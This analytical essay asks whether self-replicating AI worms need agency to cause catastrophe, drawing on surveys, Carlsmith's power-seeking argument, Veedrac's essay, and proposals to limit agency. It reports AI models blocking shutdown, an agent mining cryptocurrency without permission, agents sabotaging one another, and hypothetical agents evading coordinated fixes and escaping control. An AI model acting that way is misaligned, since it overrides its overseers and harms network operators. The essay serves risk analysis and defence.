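Expected damage is this probability times the cost of an attack. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two classes of attacker. States can certainly launch a worm and have a 10% chance of wanting to. Lone hackers have a 90% chance of wanting to and a 2% chance of being able to. The chance of an attack is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.982, or about 12%. If AI raises the hackers' capability to 25%, the chance of an attack rises to about 30%, because people who already had a motive are more likely to have the means. The worm is no more of an agent than before. With estimates from the survey and from Halstead and Righetti, the model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in extra damage from the first major attack.

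Respondents varied widely in how much they expected two remedies to reduce the risk, though the median respondent thought either would help. The first was for companies to keep the model on their own servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Some respondents expected refusals to stop only less skilled attackers, because more skilled ones could get around them or steal the model's weights. The second was to give vetted defenders unrestricted access to the model four months before an open release. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so much software.

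The answers also predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is much better at hacking. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos produced 181. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an unprotected model this capable would meet their survey's condition. The median superforecaster had expected a model to meet it around 2030, and the median expert about two years later.

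### Why some specialists are less worried

Security specialists who spoke to Live Science about Palisade Research's copying test thought it was too early to worry about AI systems roaming the internet, partly because the models are so large. The agent in the test had to move a file of about 119 gigabytes, which takes around 16 minutes even at a gigabit a second and could easily attract attention on a monitored company network. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought that anything as powerful as Mythos needs too much computing power to replicate feasibly.

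They also pointed to the weak targets and the instruction to replicate. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". Watkins thought the more immediate threat was criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

The objection about size is strong for the leading models. It is weaker for the worm at CleverHans Lab, whose model fits on one graphics processor, and it hardly applies to agents that spread as text files. Large transfers are also less suspicious on rented servers, where people often download open-weight models. The objection about weak targets may not hold for long, because in the survey's scenario AI finds serious flaws in maintained software.

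Watkins's point about criminals fits the survey well, since in both, the motive comes from people. But it gives little reason to expect less harm, because a criminal could release a self-copying agent as easily as an ordinary worm.

### Does catastrophe require an AI that plans?

A worm that cost $100 billion would not end civilisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers how AI could do something much worse, and in this argument agency is essential. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

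1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
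5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

A system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving its objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people. The go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A system with both would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

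Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or resist the cleaning. Systems that don't seek power can also do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith expects people to notice and stop them before the harm becomes existential. In a footnote, he acknowledges that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy but says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

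That footnote is the part of Carlsmith's argument that self-replication challenges most. A replicator acquires more hosts without seeking them, and selection can make it resist removal without trying, as the myxoma virus does. But selection can't adapt a replicator to a defence that no copy has met. If network operators announced that they would all install a fix on the same night, an agent that read the announcement could move its copies elsewhere beforehand, while a mindless worm would carry on as usual. Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest for permanent loss of control, because people would keep inventing new defences and a replicator would have to stay ahead of them. It doesn't show that serious harm requires agency, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does.

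#### People can supply the plans

One reply is that the AI doesn't need planning or strategic awareness, because people already have both. An intelligence agency might own a system that is very good at hacking and persuasion but has no aims. Its staff could choose the targets, decide when to hide and use the system to take power. For everyone else, the result could be as bad as a takeover by the AI itself. It could also happen sooner, since the AI would need only the first of Carlsmith's three properties.

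This reply shows that an AI can contribute to a catastrophe without being an agent. An agent is still involved, though, and it matters whether that agent is a person or an AI. Police can arrest a person, and one person can direct only so many systems at once. Human planning is also expensive. Halstead and Righetti report that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, cost at most tens of millions of dollars to write. The head of the CIA at the time put the cost of the whole operation, including intelligence work and tests on mock centrifuges, at $1 billion to $2 billion. An AI that could do some of that work would remove a real barrier to such attacks.

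The reply is weaker for self-replicating systems, because the person who decides to release one may have very little control over what its copies do next. The people behind NotPetya meant to damage Ukraine, but the worm also hit companies around the world, including some in Russia.

#### Is strong optimisation the real danger?

Veedrac (2022) argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* that the danger comes from a system's ability to find extremely good solutions. In the essay's central story, someone asks a text-predicting model how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the model for ideas, has it write code for each one, and runs the code. The model has no wants or memory, but anyone who ran the script would create an agent.

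Veedrac concludes that being very good at general tasks makes dangerous methods available to a system, and that being an agent only adds the use of them. For example, a dog is an agent but not very dangerous, and a nuclear weapon is dangerous but not an agent. In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that an agent has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it, so planning and acting are harder to separate than Veedrac suggests. Veedrac replied that the script gets its actions from the model one at a time, and that producing a good next step is still different from taking it.

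The story describes well how developers build agents now. It also fits Carlsmith's definitions, under which a system that only writes plans is not an agent, but several such systems together can be one. So a developer can't prevent agents just by making sure the model has no goals.

The story is less convincing as a general account of where harm comes from. The Slammer worm caused serious disruption by guessing at random, which is far from optimal. The user in the story can also intervene by declining to run the script. Veedrac mentions this but expects that, as models improve, even apparently ordinary advice will lead to dangerous technologies. A story can illustrate how that might happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely it is.

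### Four things agency could contribute

Agency could make a replicator more harmful by letting it find new kinds of host, avoid removal, gather resources or choose to do harm. Most of these raise the reproduction number, R, while choosing to do harm raises the damage per copy.

A higher R matters most when R is close to 1. Suppose 100 machines out of 75,000 vulnerable ones have a worm, and that a machine can't catch it again after a repair. With R at 0.8, the outbreak ends after about 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 infections. If better evasion doubles R to 1.6, the share z of machines that the worm eventually reaches is roughly the solution of

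z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

which is about 0.64, or 48,000 machines. Evasion has multiplied the number of infections almost a hundredfold. Making each of the original 500 copies ten times as destructive would have added much less.

Selection can find new kinds of host, but only through variants that happen to exist, and usually after many copies have failed. A human operator can write a new exploit and send it to copies that are already running. An AI agent can also find new kinds of host while following someone else's instruction to spread, as the CleverHans worm did when it used newly published flaws. This takes problem-solving skill but no goal of the agent's own. A worm with an elite exploit may not need new kinds of host, because it already has more than ten million machines to infect.

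**Avoiding removal.** Selection can adapt replicators well to defences they meet repeatedly. Human operators can rebuild after a setback, as they did with Emotet, which was spreading again within a year of the police raids. An AI agent may remove an obstacle simply to finish its task, which is one explanation for why some models blocked a shutdown. Preparing for an unfamiliar defence is harder, because it means predicting what the defenders will do and perhaps staying quiet in the meantime. Some phages lie dormant when uninfected bacteria are scarce, but their ancestors had met that situation many times. In a new situation, somebody or something has to plan, so an AI's own strategic awareness would probably add most to the harm here.

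**Gathering resources** often needs no agency. A virus takes over a cell's machinery, and some programs in Tierra evolved to capture processor time from others. People can also demand ransoms or pay for servers. But agents can gather resources without being asked. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, linked to Alibaba, that mined cryptocurrency without permission. An agent that had to pay for its own model every month would need to plan more flexibly, but an instruction to keep a service running could be enough to make it do so.

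People can choose to cause harm, while selection produces it only as a side effect. Those choices have made a big difference, even with worms that make no decisions themselves, such as Conficker and NotPetya. Conficker infected about ten million machines, but its operators never used them for a major attack because they feared prosecution. NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines and cost around $15,000 for each. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, of which only four damaged data.

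An AI agent may also do harm to complete an ordinary task, as when Anthropic agents sabotaged one another over conflicting instructions. An AI that wanted to do harm for its own sake might not share the fear that restrained Conficker's operators, but many people don't share it either.

| Contribution | Selection | A human operator | Problem-solving on an assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of host | Sometimes, through existing variants | Yes | Yes |
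| Avoiding removal | Yes, for defences that recur | Yes, while in contact with the copies | Often, though hiding in advance takes planning |
| Gathering resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing to do harm | No, only as a side effect | Yes | Only as a means to the task |

None of the four therefore requires an AI with a goal of its own. Such an AI could, however, combine all four in every copy at once, without an operator whom anyone could arrest or persuade to stop. The survey gives no estimate of how much this would add to the harm, because it excluded such worms.

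### Building AI with less agency

For people who think planning agents are the main danger, a natural remedy is to build AI that isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

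An AI's prediction about an election could influence the result, and an AI that learned to make its predictions come true would in effect be an agent. To avoid this, developers could ask the Scientist AI what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. They would also train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up research, to help design safer and more intelligent systems, and to check what AI agents propose to do. If an agent proposed copying its files to an unknown server, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

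Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how goal-directed and intelligent a system is and what actions it can take. A completely paralysed person, for example, may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Developers who build agents could therefore limit what the agents know, what they can do, or how far ahead they plan.

Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened, which is very close to the script in Veedrac's story. They rely on security measures and the law to prevent this, so the design deals much better with accidents than with misuse. The check could stop a company's own agents from copying themselves, but someone writing a worm wouldn't install it.

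Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would rather measure and limit agency than remove it. They divide it into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (proceeding without human guidance) and goal persistence (continuing despite obstacles). For each, they suggest finding a direction v in the model's internal activity h that tracks the trait, and then adjusting the activity as the model runs:

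h ← h + αv

A negative α would reduce the trait and a positive one would increase it. Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

Nobody has shown that these adjustments work reliably across different agents. It also isn't obvious which settings are right. Boddy and Joseph suggest high persistence for agents that run critical infrastructure, to keep them reliable, but persistence may have led some models to block a shutdown. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also change the settings. A limit on agency wouldn't help against a worm like Slammer, which would score close to zero on all three measures.

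### Defences that ignore motive

Fixing a software flaw protects a machine whatever the attacker wants. If each copy of a worm would otherwise produce R new ones, defenders can stop the growth by protecting a share of machines equal to

1 − 1/R

To stop the spread, defenders have to protect 37.5% of machines when R is 1.6 and 75% when R is 4. The calculation doesn't include the worm's motive, but the worm's abilities still matter, because if it can switch between flaws, defenders have to fix more of them on more machines.

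Users may also have to install fixes faster. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a fix. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% now do so within two weeks to three months for widely used software. But a fix reveals the flaw, and in one test Mythos wrote its first working exploit within 31 minutes of a fix's release. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect AI to increase the risk from worms in the short term. The longer-term effect is less clear, because developers can use the same AI to find flaws before they release software, and might start to benefit after six to twelve months.

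Defenders can also reduce the damage per copy. NotPetya nearly wiped all of the shipping company Maersk's data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. Companies can deliberately keep a backup offline, which helps just as much whether the worm came from people or an AI agent.
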